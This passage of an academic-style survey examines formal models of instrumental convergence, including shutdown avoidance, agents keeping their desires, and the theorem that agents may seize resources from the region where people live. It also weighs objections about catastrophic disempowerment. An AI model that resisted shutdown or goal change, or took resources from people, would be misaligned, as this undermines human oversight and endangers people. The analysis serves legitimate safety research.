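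If an agent values two endings at 1 and the third at 0, the veto is worth 1 and the boost 0.8, so the agent prefers to rule out the worst ending. If it values one ending at 1 and the others at 0, the veto is worth 0.5 and the boost 0.6, so it prefers to raise the chance of the best ending.

Rearranging the utilities doesn't change which option is preferred here, because each option treats all the endings alike. All the goals in an orbit therefore favor the same option, but that option differs between orbits. A symmetric distribution can put nearly all its weight on goals that favor either one, so symmetry alone can't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

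Tarsney considers measuring an agent's power by finding the highest probability it could give each set of outcomes, then averaging these probabilities. The veto scores higher on this measure, 0.69 to the boost's 0.65, but hard-to-please agents still prefer the boost.

The disagreement shrinks as the boost approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the boost gives the chosen ending probability x and splits the remainder equally. If the best ending is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, the boost is better when m is below 2 − 1/x. With uniform utilities, rescaled in this way, m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so 2 − 1/x is also the share of goals that favour the boost:

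| Probability of the chosen ending, x | Share of goals that favour the boost |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He expects it to be much less predictive for agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent may want.

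The risk of failure matters even when success would bring absolute power. An attempt that succeeds three times in four and otherwise ends in the worst outcome has an expected value of 0.75, and it is better than the veto under only half of these goals.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a numerical value to every "world", or complete way things might turn out. He assumes that each world's value has the same average, is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the values of other worlds. A world includes the act Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

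In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent values, each distributed symmetrically around the average, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds even if one act saves Sia's life and the other ends it, however many worlds either might lead to.

With three or more acts, the chances of being best can differ. Gallow proves that if desires follow a normal distribution, an act is more likely to be best when it leaves less to chance. An act with several possible results averages good worlds with bad ones, so it is less likely to have the highest value. Suppose one act leads to a single world, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and a third to any of four with equal probability. Their chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and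 29%.

Gallow sees no reason why survival, technology or resources should generally leave less to chance. A highly disruptive agent's survival may even make the future less predictable than its death would.

He finds two more biases in multi-stage decisions. In one example, a new prize appears each day, and Sia can take it and end the game or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

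The same reasoning makes Sia more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that she can keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She compares the one world in which her desires change with the better of the two in which they don't. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, by the same calculation as for going right in the three-ending game.

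Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general claim about goals in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. Gallow's calculation avoids part of this objection by treating a change in desires as an act that Sia evaluates beforehand, using the desires she still has.

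A bias towards options that leave more choices for later can favour risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death and further choices if she lives. In a simple version, survivors choose between two new endings, and every ending, including death and the safe option, has an independent uniform value between 0 and 1. Playing has an expected value of 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 2/3, or about 0.64. Because the safe option's value is uniform between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that playing is the better choice. With ten endings for survivors, the probability is 0.84.

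The biases can also conflict. In a forum reply to critics, Gallow noted that a choice that leads to more choices may also leave more to chance, and said he didn't know which bias would be stronger in the case they were discussing.

### Why the verdicts on survival differ

Turner and colleagues' results are consistent with Gallow's verdict on Russian roulette. In their model, the safe option would also be a single ending, which patient agents tend to avoid. The disagreement about survival comes mainly from what staying alive allows the agent to do and whether it could get the same outcome dead or alive.

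The table shows the probability that an agent avoids shutdown when its utilities are independent and uniform and a coin toss settles ties. In the last column, an ending reached after shutdown counts as a different outcome from the same ending reached while the agent is on, and has its own utility.

| What shutdown brings | What an agent that stays on can choose | Goals value only the ending | Goals also value being on or off |
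|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | Cherry only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ghost | Cherry or apple | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ghost | Any of the three | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Each ending with probability 1/3 | Any of the three | 1 | 5/6 |

Gallow's even odds are in the top row, where survival is a single act with a single result. In the next row, survival keeps two endings available, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney's argument applies to the two lower rows of the third column, because he supposes that a surviving agent could also have whatever outcome would follow its death. If goals distinguish between that outcome with the agent alive and the same outcome after its death, as Gallow's do, the probability falls from 1 to 5/6.

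Gallow would attribute the higher figures to the bias towards later choices. But even in a one-off decision, his even odds apply only when comparing two individual acts. Suppose Sia has ten acts, each certain to lead to a single world, and only one of them is shutdown. She is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular alternative as she is to prefer that alternative to shutdown. If the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, however, she chooses some act other than shutdown with probability 9/10. Turner and colleagues in effect count all the acts that avoid shutdown together.

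Their orbit majorities don't require independent values or symmetry around the average, but Gallow's even odds depend on both. Suppose an agent's value for each world is independently 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The agent then prefers a coin toss between two worlds to a guaranteed third world with probability 0.17, and has the opposite preference with probability 0.10. Gallow's assumptions exclude agents that value so few worlds, which is how he gets definite odds where Tarsney finds none.

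### Starting from resources

None of these results shows that agents will acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do get such a result, but from a model that assumes resources from the start. Their agent values the final state of each region separately, and its utility is the sum of those values. They call a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves the resources it uses and yields something extra. For example, solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

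Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in a particular region. They prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if the agent can gain them without interfering with its plans elsewhere, and if they would let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could. They extend this to an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

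An example illustrates the result with regions made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants 1s in the regions it values.

Suppose a region the agent values contains four 0s and another region contains four intact bits. If the agent leaves the other region alone, it must burn two of its own bits to change the remaining two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns the other region's bits instead, it ends with four 1s. By the theorem, the agent will therefore interfere unless the other region's state can change its utility by at least 2.

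The result holds for every goal that meets the conditions, so it doesn't depend on what most goals favor. But the model gives no estimate of how common such goals are. If an agent's utilities for the states of a region were drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that it was exactly indifferent to the region would be zero. The result therefore matters in practice only if real goals give little weight to the places where people live.

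The model also assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, since they only add to its available actions. It represents self-preservation only crudely, for instance through a rule that the agent loses all useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue for the factual claim that the region where people live offers a cheap lunch. They point out that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. These figures cover the energy an agent could gain, but not the resources it would use to overcome human resistance. In the model, the agent trades with people for as long as trade yields more than force.

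### Useful, pursued, or pursued to a catastrophic degree

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims:

- Something such as power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Gallow also distinguishes the first two. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The inference from seeking power to causing catastrophe is weaker still. Thorstad observes that most people want money but few rob banks to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care a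 little about the people in other states.

In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad adds that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals and hinder another. This is a good objection to informal arguments, but the formal results already allow for it, because a utility function combines everything the agent cares about. The objection applies to the formal results only when the modelled outcomes omit something that matters to the agent, such as whether it had to harm people to gain power.

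| Result | Useful | Pursued | Pursued to a catastrophic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | POWER, by definition | Open options and avoiding shutdown, for most goals in an orbit | Not proved |
| Tarsney | Larger sets of lotteries | Yes, where his rankings apply | Only with further assumptions about opportunities, costs and other agents |
| Gallow | Power, if it costs nothing | Later choices and present desires, in many decisions | No |
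| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Resources, by assumption | Yes, under their conditions | Possible in the model, if the agent cares little enough about the human region |

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' shutdown results bear on whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, not on whether it would try. The two questions would be the same if the agent could avoid shutdown only by disempowering everyone, but the theorems don't show this. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources would come closer to addressing whether an agent would try to disempower people.

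Tarsney's result about absolute power also leaves a gap, because one agent's power needn't reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without taking power from the others. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and don't defer to one another, but he hasn't proved it.

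Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems come closest to the catastrophic claim. Thorstad (2024) objects that they directly support premises about trade-offs, not instrumental convergence. An agent that would sacrifice the human region for gains elsewhere is dangerous because of how little it values that region.

Defenders can reply that they offered these results as one premise of a longer argument. Tarsney says he aims to partly vindicate one premise. The argument also needs the premises that developers can't be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent with that tendency would be catastrophically dangerous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise say their simple model doesn't show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous.

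This is a fair reply to the complaint that no single theorem shows that catastrophe will follow. It works less well against Thorstad's objection that permuted goals don't influence an agent's behaviour, because the longer argument still needs a link between random goals and the goals of trained systems. Tarsney is right that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but his theorems give probabilities for agents with randomly generated goals, and he says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual future systems as anything close to random.
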